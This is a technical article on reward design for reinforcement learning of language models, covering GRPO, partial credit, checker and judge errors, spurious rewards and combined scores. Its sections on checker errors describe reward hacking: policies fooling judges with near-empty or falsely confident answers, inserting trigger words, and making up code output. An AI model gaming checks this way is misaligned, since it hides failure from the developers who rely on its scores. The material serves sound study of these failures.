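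A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies. The reward model with the lowest score on RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it raised its own scores the most, but it was too inaccurate to bring the largest gain in quality. The reward model that gave the best result varied from policy to policy, as the theory predicts.

Multiplying the scores increases their variance, but it didn't change the trends in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues. They suggest that it magnifies noise in the estimated gradient along with the signal. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) instead proposes recalculating the scores using each response's probability under the starting policy. It cites the theorem of Razin and colleagues as a guarantee of faster training, but the theorem shows only that low variance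 makes training slow, so raising the variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

### When the algorithm rescales the scores

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which seems to make the distance between scores irrelevant. Judge A's scores of 0.90 to 0.93 and judge B's scores of 0 to 1 both give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Razin and colleagues' main experiments instead used REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average score of the other responses in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation.

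For exact scores, the objection is largely right. If a program gives the same response the same score every time, GRPO loses nothing when the gaps are small. Most judges are not so consistent, though. Suppose that each score contains independent random noise with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of σ√2, and if the noise follows a bell curve, the chance that the worse of two responses gets the higher score is

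$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Δ is the true gap and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.02, judge A swaps its top two responses about 36% of the time, because they are only 0.01 apart. Judge B's top two are 0.33 apart, and it practically never swaps them. Only the ratio of the gap to the noise matters:

| Gap divided by noise | Chance of a swap |
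|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.2% |

One response therefore scores clearly higher than another when the gap between their scores is several times the noise, however many points that is. The same amount of noise accounts for about 70% of the expected variance in judge A's scores for the group and about 0.2% in judge B's. GRPO rescales both sets of scores to the same spread, so most of what the policy learns from judge A is noise.

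*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by modelling each score as a true value plus noise. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every prompt the same total weight in the update, including prompts whose scores differ by little more than noise. In the paper's experiments, removing the division improved results when scores were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and free of noise.

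A more extreme case appears in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which studies language models that recommend items. If seven of eight responses have the same score and one scores a single small step higher, that response gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same as if it were right and the rest were wrong. Some of the rewards in this setting depend on proportions estimated from a limited number of people. An estimate of 50% based on 100 people has a standard error of 5 points, so if the step is no larger than that, the sign of the advantage depends on which people were sampled.

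### Groups in which every score is the same

Pass/fail scores avoid this problem because any two scores that differ are a full point apart. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* calculates that in a group of eight with at least one pass and one fail, the standard deviation lies between 0.354 and 0.535. Dividing by it can magnify a difference at most 2.8 times, while graded scores have no such limit.

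The drawback of pass/fail scores is ties. If each response passes independently with probability p, the chance that a group of G responses contains only passes or only fails is

$$P(\text{tie}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For a group of 16 responses, the size DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the chance that all of them get the same pass/fail score is about 0.003% when the policy succeeds half the time. It rises to 44% at a success rate of 5% or 95%, and to 85% at 1% or 99%. Pass/fail scores are therefore most informative on problems of medium difficulty, and fewer of these remain as the policy masters them during training.

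A tied group takes as much compute to sample as any other, but its scores contribute nothing to the update, and it can also harm training. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained models on multi-turn tasks such as puzzles and web shopping. They sorted the prompts into six bins by reward variance and measured what contributed to the gradient. The scores contributed more as the variance grew, while the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output contributed the same amount throughout, so these two dominated the update on prompts with little variance. Wang and colleagues blame this for what they call template collapse, in which the model's reasoning still varies in wording but depends less and less on the problem.

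Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO), which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, discards tied groups, a step called dynamic sampling. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares it with GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation. DAPO instead changes which groups take part in the update. If 44% of groups tie, a developer who discards them must sample about 1.8 times as many groups to fill a batch of the same size.

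Wang and colleagues discard prompts with low variance as well as those with none. At each step, they rank the prompts by variance and keep those with the most until they reach a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. To test whether variance matters, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on only a quarter of the prompts at each step, using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

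| Prompts used at each step | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Quarter with the highest variance | 21.1% |
| Second quarter | 19.5% |
| Third quarter | 10.7% |
| Quarter with the lowest variance | 11.0% |

This looks more like a step between the upper and lower halves than the steady decline Wang and colleagues describe. A step makes sense because the variance in both lower quarters was close to zero.

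Across four tasks, filtering raised the average success rate by 6.9 points with PPO, 3.7 with GRPO, 2.9 with DAPO and 0.8 with Dr. GRPO. The gain with DAPO suggests that nearly tied groups can be worth discarding too. Single results call for some caution, because the paper's tables give both 12.9% and 15.6% for what appears to be the same unfiltered run on Sokoban, and filtering made GRPO 3 points worse on the game FrozenLake.

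Variance is a poor guide when scores depend heavily on luck. In FrozenLake, the player slips at random on the ice, so the same plan may succeed once and fail the next time. As Wang and colleagues made the ice more slippery, filtering helped less, and at the highest levels it no longer helped, because the variance reflected luck more than the quality of the plan. Creating variance artificially also worked less well than filtering. When they kept every Sokoban prompt but used only the best and worst attempts at each, the success rate was 16.8%, compared with 23.6% when they filtered out whole prompts.

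Groups in which every response is correct can also remain in use. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) adds k artificial responses with a score of 0 to a group of G correct ones, which gives each correct response an advantage of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{k(G+k-1)}{G(G+k)}}$$

With eight correct responses, adding one artificial zero gives each response an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight gives 0.97. Adding more zeros increases the advantage further, but the paper warns that a larger advantage doesn't improve performance. All eight correct responses also get the same advantage, so the method reinforces what the policy already does without favouring the best solution.

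### Partial credit

Graded scores can break ties on hard problems. If a policy writes 16 programs and none of them works, they all get the same pass/fail score, but a score based on the share of tests passed can rank a program that passes 8 out of 10 tests above one that passes none. OpenAI's guide to graders recommends smooth scores over pass/fail ones, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues for them on hard problems in particular.

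According to the same work, graded scores differ in how easily a policy can exploit them. The safest scores measure the goal almost directly, such as the overlap between the image region a model marks and the correct region. Scoring a written answer by the words it shares with a reference is riskier, because a response can contain the right words without answering the question. Scoring a program by the tests it passes is between the two in risk, since a program may pass weak tests and still be wrong.

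Paying for near misses can also change which answer is the best bet. *MENLO* (2025) trains models to grade the quality of text in 47 languages, and gives 1 point for the correct grade and half a point for a grade that is one off. Suppose that the model thinks the correct grade is 3 with a probability of 45%, 5 with a probability of 45% and 4 with a probability of 10%. Answering 3 earns 0.5 on average (0.45 plus half of 0.10), and answering 4 earns 0.55 (0.10 plus half of 0.90). The model does best by giving the grade it considers least likely. This is sensible if small errors are acceptable but not if only the exact grade is useful. (Potential-based shaping, a special form of partial credit, is designed to leave the best policy unchanged.)

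Training may also stall on mediocre responses, a danger that Shang and colleagues identified and also demonstrate for automatically checked tasks. Partial credit can slow learning when the starting policy is noticeably more likely to write partly correct responses than fully correct ones. This is awkward because pass/fail scores also work poorly for a policy that rarely gets a problem fully right, since they produce so many ties.

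### When the simpler score wins

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison so far in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models to write programs, using either a pass/fail score, which requires a program to pass every test, or the share of tests passed, and kept everything else the same. They measured how often a single attempt at a new problem was fully correct, and how often at least one of 16 attempts was.

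| Model and algorithm | One attempt: pass/fail | One attempt: share of tests | 16 attempts: pass/fail | 16 attempts: share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

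Partial credit sped up the early stages of the first run but did not lead to a better model. On single attempts, models trained with either score did about equally well, except for Qwen3-4B, which did better with pass/fail. With 16 attempts, all four models did better with pass/fail. Each of those gaps was only seven to nine of the 403 test problems, so their consistency is stronger evidence than any single gap. Giving harder tests more weight did not help. Using partial credit for the first third of training and pass/fail afterwards gave about the same result as using pass/fail throughout.

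The graded scores did separate the programs, with at least three different scores in 77.5% of the groups that were not completely tied. Li and colleagues therefore looked at the direction of the updates. They took 392 problems on which none of the 16 sampled programs had passed every test, and found a correct program for each problem. They then made one small update based on the 16 failures and checked whether the correct program became more likely. Overall, it hardly became more likely, because some failures pushed the policy towards the correct program and others pushed it away.

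In one problem, a program must multiply all the numbers in a grid except one and give the remainder after dividing the product by 12,345. A crude program that multiplies everything together and then divides passed 84% of the tests before the numbers became so large that it ran out of time. Another program took a more promising approach but passed fewer tests because of a mistake that needed only a small correction. Partial credit made the model more likely to write the crude program and less likely to write the promising one.

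To see how common this is, Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to sort the failed programs into those that a small fix could repair and those that took the wrong approach. Both kinds occurred in 318 of the 392 problems. In 36.5% of those 318, the best program with the wrong approach passed more tests than the best repairable one. In 57.4% of all 392 problems, at least one program with the wrong approach had a positive advantage while a repairable one had a negative advantage. These figures depend on one model's labels, but they agree with the test of the updates, which did not use the labels. Scoring programs by the share of tests passed therefore spreads the scores out but often puts them in the wrong order.

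Other comparisons are smaller, and their results are closer. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using tools, and scored its answers either by exact match or by the words they shared with the reference answer. Across five benchmarks, exact match averaged 48.0 and shared words 48.2. Partial credit for shared words improved results on factual questions, from 40.4 to 41.6 on one benchmark and from 21.1 to 22.9 on another. It hurt results on school mathematics and financial questions, where an answer with a wrong sign or digit can share most of its words with the right one and still be useless.

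*R3S* (2026) compared two ways of scoring translated mathematics problems. The pass/fail score measured whether a model could solve the translation at least once. The graded score gave full credit if the model solved the translation nearly as often as the English original, and half credit if it solved the translation less often. Pass/fail scoring led to 47.4% accuracy on a multilingual test, and graded scoring led to 46.8%. The difference is too small to settle much, but the explanation fits the argument about noise. With only a few attempts per translation, the measured success rate is unreliable, and whether the model succeeded at all is a more reliable measure.

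Pradipta's bachelor's thesis, *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, reports a much larger gap. A small model trained on correctness and format alone solved 48.4% of a set of school mathematics problems. Models trained with two richer reward functions, which added small rewards for features such as length and varied wording, solved only 22.8% and 29.9%. Pradipta trained five models with each reward function, but the experiment tested adding more checks, not grading one check more finely. One plausible reason for the gap is how GRPO treats ties in correctness. The richer reward functions scored a very short wrong answer 0.08 lower than a long wrong one. When every answer in a group is wrong, only differences like this remain, and standardising turns them into full-sized advantages, so the model learns to write at length.

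In most of these comparisons the policy succeeded often enough to learn from pass/fail scores. In Li and colleagues' main run, for example, the model trained on pass/fail could solve 77% of its training problems. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, wanted to make non-zero rewards less rare. They scored answers to medical questions against rubrics with several criteria each, and combined the verdicts into a graded score so that an answer could earn partial credit.

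Their model's accuracy on heart-related questions rose from 36.2% to 50.2% after training with graded scores, close to the 50.8% of a far larger model. The 36.2% baseline is the original model, not one trained on pass/fail scores, and some of the gain may come from the supervised fine-tuning that preceded reinforcement learning. Still, partial credit is easier to justify in medicine than in programming, because a medical answer that meets most of its criteria is usually of some use to the patient, whereas a program that passes most of its tests may have to be rewritten from scratch.

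## Making each check consistent

Partial credit helps only if the check that awards it is consistent, meaning both repeatable and uniform. A check is repeatable if it gives the same response the same score every time, and uniform if it holds all responses to the same criteria. A program that compares text character by character is repeatable, but it isn't uniform if it accepts "1/2" and rejects "0.5". A judge can be uniform but not repeatable, favouring no particular kind of answer but passing a borderline one in one grading and failing it in the next.

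Grading a response several times and averaging the scores makes a check more repeatable. If the gradings vary independently, averaging four of them halves the noise. Averaging does not remove an error that recurs in every grading, such as a judge's preference for whichever response comes first. Shuffling the responses before each grading turns that preference into random noise, which averaging can then reduce. When DeepSeek prepared preference pairs for *DeepSeek-R1*, a judge compared each pair four times, with the responses in a random order each time. DeepSeek averaged the results and kept only the pairs with a clear winner.

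Language models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an estimate that a panel of nine leading judges is worth only about two independent votes.

### How task checks work

An answer checker for mathematics extracts the final answer from the response, parses it and compares it with a reference, and each step can fail. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that parsing can alter the reference itself, and that Math-Verify, a popular checker, may misjudge unusual formatting or problems with several answers. The comparison can also be too strict or too loose. One of OpenAI's text graders passes any response that contains the reference, so if the reference is 408, it also passes "1408" and a list of guesses that includes 408.

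A checker's settings can affect which answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of four configurations of common mathematics checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correctly rewritten answers. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. Developers therefore need to test the exact configuration they will use in training.

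The usual check for programs is a set of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Fireworks AI's *Evaluators*, a guide for the company's customers, recommends a score of 0 for code that crashes or runs too long. A time limit can make this check less repeatable, because a slow program may pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one.

The main weakness of unit tests is that they cover only some inputs. Gupta and Joshi report that measured success rates on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, fell by up to 28.9% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold. Automatically added tests can also be wrong. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote rejected the known correct solution.

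When no program can test a property, a judge can mark a response against a rubric one criterion at a time. Ahmadi and colleagues, who used this method, argue that it is less brittle than asking for one overall score. The judge answers a narrower question each time, but the wording of that question matters more.

A criterion with negative points should describe the fault it penalises. One illustrative rubric for a question about chest pain gives 2 points for advising immediate emergency evaluation, 2 for mentioning the emergency services, 1 for listing warning signs and −2 for "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions". If a judge takes the last criterion literally, an answer that meets all four criteria scores 3, while one that meets the first three but gives dangerous advice about medication scores 5. A judge that guesses the intended meaning reverses these scores. The criterion should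 instead read "Gives unsafe medication instructions".

### Format checks and DeepSeek-R1's rewards

A format check tests the form of a response but not whether its content is correct. It may check for required tags, or test whether the output is valid JSON (a common format for structured data) and follows a schema, which lists the required fields and their types. These checks take little compute and give the same result every time, but Fireworks AI warns that a model trained on a format check alone may produce valid JSON with wrong contents.

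DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward function added an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. For the accuracy reward, DeepSeek required the model to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, so that a program could find it. The format reward checked that the model had enclosed its reasoning in a pair of tags.

DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models to fix such flaws would also have taken considerable computing power and complicated the process. When it trained the later DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek did use reward models for general requests, which have no reference answer. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training on preference scores could lead to reward hacking.

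DeepSeek-R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and the simple checks did not penalise this. For DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

### Random error weakens the signal

Suppose a pass/fail check passes correct answers at a rate t and wrong ones at a rate f, and its errors depend on nothing except whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then scores t on average and a wrong one f, so the expected gap is t − f. This is also how much more often the check puts a correct and a wrong answer in the right order than in the wrong one:

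$$P(\text{right order}) - P(\text{wrong order}) = t(1-f) - f(1-t) = t - f$$

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the check orders the pair correctly 72% of the time and wrongly 2% of the time, and the other 26% are ties. The gap is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect check. As long as t is greater than f, correct answers score higher on average and training favours them, but with a weaker signal. If t equals f, the scores carry no information, and if t is smaller, training favours wrong answers.

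Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculated how this affects GRPO. After standardising, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by

$$\frac{t-f}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores that the check gives. The table applies this formula to a perfect check and three imperfect ones, each with a gap of 0.7:

| Share of correct answers | Perfect check | t = 0.9, f = 0.2 | t = 0.7, f = 0 | t = 1, f = 0.3 |
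|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 2.74 | 1.45 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 1.45 | 2.74 |

Passing wrong answers does more damage than failing right ones when correct answers are rare, and less when they are common. A strict check is therefore preferable on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report a result from Rad and colleagues' programming experiments that fits this. With a gap of 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when the check's errors were mostly wrongful failures and 14.6% when they were mostly wrongful passes. It reached 20.8% when the check made no errors, so most of the problems were hard for this model.

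In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, random errors in the check affect how fast the policy learns, but it eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect check, provided that t exceeds f. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly changed some of the scores. As predicted, accuracy rose when t exceeded f and fell when t was below f.

The result depends on unlimited training without a KL penalty. With a penalty, narrowing the gap between the scores for right and wrong answers lowers the highest share of right answers the policy can reach. In the toy policy with β = 1, narrowing the gap from 1 to 0.7 lowers that share from 73% to 67%. With β = 0.1, the drop is negligible.

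Some models also tolerate random scoring errors much less well than others. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the scores reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning.

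### Systematic error changes the goal

The policy can't exploit random error, because no change in its responses makes a lucky pass more likely. A systematic error depends on some feature of the response, which the policy can learn to produce. Suppose that the check with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 has one weakness: it passes 95% of wrong answers that end with a confident claim to have verified the result. At the start, 40% of the policy's answers are correct, 59% are ordinary wrong answers and 1% are wrong answers of this kind. The check passes about 21% of all wrong answers, so an audit would probably miss the weakness.

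Training on the average score still favours this kind of answer over all others, including correct ones. Under the best policy, which weights each answer by exp(score/β), only 4% of answers make the false claim when β = 0.1, because correct answers are much more common at the start. The share rises to 79% with β = 0.01 and almost 100% with β = 0.001. Actual training may reach the best policy slowly or never, because it can reinforce only the answers that the policy writes.

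In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors on sums of decimal numbers, which a program can always compute correctly. They added one error at a time to an exact checker and trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps.

| Error added to the checker | Typical effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Randomly passes wrong answers or fails right ones | Slower rise to a similar level |
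| Fails right answers in a common format | Slower rise to a similar level |
| Fails right answers written in English | Long delay, then improvement |
| Passes answers close to the right number | Rises, then stalls |
| Passes any response with the word "Certainly" | Rises, then stalls |
| Passes any response with the word "python" | Collapses |

A model can still learn the task from a checker that wrongly fails certain responses, because it learns to avoid whatever makes them fail. When the checker rejected English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. The OLMo model instead inserted repetitive English words, which confused the language detector.

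Wrongful passes did more damage because the policy could earn full marks without getting better at arithmetic. In the experiment with nearly right numbers, almost every response passed after about 50 steps, so the scores differed little and gave the policy little to learn from.

The effect of a word depended on the behaviour that came with it. With "Certainly", the OLMo model put the word at the start of mostly sound working, and Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3%. With "python", it wrote code and made up the output instead of calculating, and its final accuracy was 0.6%. The final accuracy with an exact checker was 85.6%.

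Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases and found that the outcome depended largely on how often the starting policy used a phrase and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases that appeared in bad responses led to collapse, while rare ones usually gradually disappeared. An error rate measured before training captures neither factor. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results.

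Using an exact checker every tenth step mostly prevented the stalls, but preventing the collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct working.

### Errors shared by a whole group

The effect of random errors also depends on whether they occur in single responses or whole groups. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. In some runs they reversed every test result for a random 10% of groups, and in others they did so for a random 10% of individual programs. The best average score on 90 other problems was 0.900 without errors, 0.891 with errors in whole groups and 0.864 with errors in individual programs.

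Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. If this happens to a share p of groups, the expected update before clipping is

$$(1-2p) \times \text{the correct update}$$

so at 10% it keeps 80% of its strength. An error in a single response also changes the group's mean and standard deviation. If all the programs in a group are correct, one wrongly failed program breaks the tie and receives a large negative advantage.

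Reversing 20% of groups lowered performance by less than 1 point on average late in training, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a judge that predicted their results, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. These were single runs, and the two judges differed in both the number and kind of errors they made.

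### How real checkers fail

In mathematics, programmed checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while judges more often accept wrong ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested both on 8,000 responses to problems from four training datasets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference, and these agreed closely with human annotators' verdicts on a sample of 1,000.

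Over 99% of the answers that the programmed checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected about 14% of all correct answers, and 22% on the hardest dataset. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which could solve problems with more complicated answers. A check that works early in training may therefore become less accurate as the policy improves.

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with three versions of the check. One used rules alone. The other two sent every answer that the rules rejected to a small judge, either an off-the-shelf model or the same model after extra training in checking answers. The extra training raised the share of correct answers that the judge passed on the fixed test set from 49% to 62%.

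| Check | Best average on six mathematics tests | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0% | Stable |
| Rules, then off-the-shelf judge | 57.3% | Stable |
| Rules, then specially trained judge | 55.6% | Collapsed late in the run |

The off-the-shelf judge improved results but increased training time by 25.7%. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong judge matters most when answers are hard to verify. With the specially trained judge, the training score jumped after about 450 steps, while the score from GPT-4o fell steeply towards the end. The policy had learned to produce responses with almost no content, which the specially trained judge accepted.

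Huang and colleagues then tested a range of judges on responses that contained no real solution. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict were often fooled, in the worst case 77.9% of the time. Judges trained to give only a verdict were almost never fooled, and when Huang and colleagues trained a policy with one of them, the judge's scores stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout. The off-the-shelf judge from the main experiment was also easy to fool. Its training run may have stayed stable only because the policy never produced responses that fooled it, so stable training doesn't prove that a judge is reliable.

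Other studies have found the same problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which 5 of 10 runs with a pass/fail judge collapsed, mostly because the policy had learned to submit empty answers. Larger judges were not reliably safer in the studies Gupta and Joshi survey. Before training, a developer can at least test whether the judge passes blank, irrelevant or superficially confident answers.

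Marking a rubric one criterion at a time doesn't remove judges' errors either. In a comparison with a panel of leading models that Gupta and Joshi cite, a weak judge wrongly passed 10.3% of criteria on medical rubrics and wrongly failed 6.8%. On science rubrics the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. (A policy can learn to exploit such errors, just as it can with a single verdict.)

### When random rewards seem to work

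If the score is a coin toss, t equals f, and training should teach the policy nothing. But in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release.

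Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which may reinforce habits that the model already has, here reasoning in the style of computer code. Suppose that clipping stops an update once a token's probability has risen by 20%. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, but one with a probability of 90% never does, because it cannot rise above 100%. Random rewards raise and lower token probabilities equally often, but clipping cuts short more of the increases for rare tokens, so common tokens become more likely.

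Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500 when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the Qwen model on calculation problems it could not have memorised. Accuracy rose steadily with correct rewards, fluctuated slightly with random ones, and collapsed when the rewards were reversed. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the internal workings of Qwen models and proposed that training with spurious rewards makes them retrieve stored answers instead of working them out.

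*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It argues that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful signal, and it reports gains in models outside the Qwen family, which are harder to attribute to Qwen models having memorised test data. According to the paper, clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is, which can help a model that is already strong.

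*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also emphasises what the model can already do. It reports training a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper suggests that some random updates happen to reinforce useful behaviour that the prompt brings out.

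Memorisation is the most convincing explanation for the Qwen model's gains on MATH-500, because those gains did not carry over to new problems. It cannot easily explain gains in other models. Every explanation depends on the model already having the answers or skills in some form, so none of them implies that a random check can teach a new skill.

Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing any reward function with random rewards, and testing it on more than one model family and on problems newer than the model. Few studies do so. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. An improvement in a Qwen model on an old mathematics test is therefore weak evidence that the check used in training was any good.

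## Combining checks into one score

A training algorithm needs one number for each response, but most tasks need several checks. Even perfectly accurate checks can give a bad ranking if a developer combines them badly. Suppose a model answers questions about medicines, and four checks score each response from 0 to 1 for correctness, format, safety and length.

| Response | Task | Format | Safety | Length | Sum | Product | Gated score |
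|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right but long | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.94 |
| B: wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| C: right, wrong format | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0 | 0.86 |
| D: right but dangerous | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses gates. A gate is a check that a response must pass before another check can earn it anything:

$$r = \text{safety} \times (0.8\,\text{task} + 0.1\,\text{format} + 0.1\,\text{task} \times \text{length})$$

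Here safety gates the whole score, and the task check gates length, so a wrong answer earns nothing for being short.

### Sums and weights

With a plain sum, the wrong answer B scores higher than the correct answer C because B is neater and shorter. GRPO turns the sums into advantages of +1.41 for A, −1.41 for C and 0 for B and D. Training therefore makes the correct answer C less likely and does not penalise the wrong answer B or the dangerous answer D.

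Adding scores makes sense only if a gain on one check can always make up for a loss on another at a fixed rate. Weights set that rate. For C to beat B, the weights must satisfy

$$w_{\text{task}} > w_{\text{format}} + 0.4\,w_{\text{length}}$$

The task weight must exceed the format and length weights combined to guarantee that every correct answer beats every equally safe wrong one. For safety to come before everything else, its weight must exceed the other three combined. Weights of 1 for length, 2 for format, 4 for the task and 8 for safety meet both conditions. With these weights, A scores 14.4, C 12.6, B 11 and D 7, which is the same order as under the gated score.

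The two methods still differ when every response in a group is dangerous. The weighted sum then favours the most accurate dangerous response, so training makes accurate dangerous responses more likely. With a safety gate, all the responses score 0, so the scores contribute nothing to the update.

### Products and gates

Multiplying the scores gives a response 0 overall if it scores 0 on any check. This suits tasks where any single fault makes a response useless. In the example, multiplying puts A first but gives C and D the same score, although a correct answer in the wrong format (C) is much better than a dangerous one (D).

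Multiplying scores also amplifies small faults in a response and errors in the checks. A response that scores 0.8 on each of five checks gets 0.33 overall. If four pass/fail checks each wrongly fail 5% of flawless responses, independently of one another, about 19% of those responses score 0. When scores can be negative, multiplying them can also reward the policy for breaking the format. If correctness runs from −3 to 3 and format is 0 or 1, a completely wrong answer scores −3 in the right format and 0 in the wrong one.

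Gates let a developer choose which checks a response must pass to earn each part of the score. In the formula above, a safe correct answer scores at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most 0.1, whatever their format and length. GRPO gives A and C advantages of +1.09 and +0.90, and gives B and D advantages of −0.88 and −1.11. For a graded check, the developer also has to choose the score needed to pass the gate.

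### How gates can starve a weak model

Suppose a weak policy answers correctly 10% of the time, uses the right format 50% of the time and is safe 90% of the time, all independently. Only 4.5% of its responses pass all three checks. If the score is the product of the three checks, every response scores 0 in 48% of groups of 16, compared with 19% if the score depends on correctness alone. Groups where every response scores 0 provide no training signal, even when some of the responses are correct.

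The gated formula avoids much of this because it rewards correct format whether or not the answer is right. A weak policy can learn the format first, which also makes its answers easier for a program to extract. However, a safe answer that is both wrong and in the wrong format scores 0, the same as a dangerous answer, so a policy that gives many such answers has less incentive to be safe.

In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared adding check scores with multiplying them while testing their own method. They trained three small models on multiple-choice science questions, with one pass/fail check for the answer and another for the format. The overall score below is the average of format, accuracy and the share of responses that passed both checks, across two science tests.

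| Model | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 41.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 63.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 68.7 | 67.6 |

The large drop for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct came from the harder test, GPQA. The model used the right format in 77.5% of its responses after training with the sum, but in only 38.0% after training with the product. Its accuracy was 27.9% in both cases, little better than guessing among four options. This fits the starvation explanation, since a product rewards the right format only when the answer is also correct.

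The product did better than the sum in a second task, where Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had to write tool calls, which are requests to outside programs. With the product as its reward, the model scored 33.7% on a strict measure of correctness, compared with 27.8% with the sum, and used the right format 88.2% of the time instead of 64.4%. The correctness score ran from −3 to 3 while format was worth at most 1 point, so the plain sum gave format little weight.

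### Standardising each check separately

A check with a wide range of scores can dominate a sum even if the developer considers it no more important than the others. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, observed this when training without reference answers. They scored each response by how many others in its group gave the same answer and by how confident the model was in its words. When they combined the two scores before standardising, the confidence score influenced the gradient about ten times as much as the agreement score.

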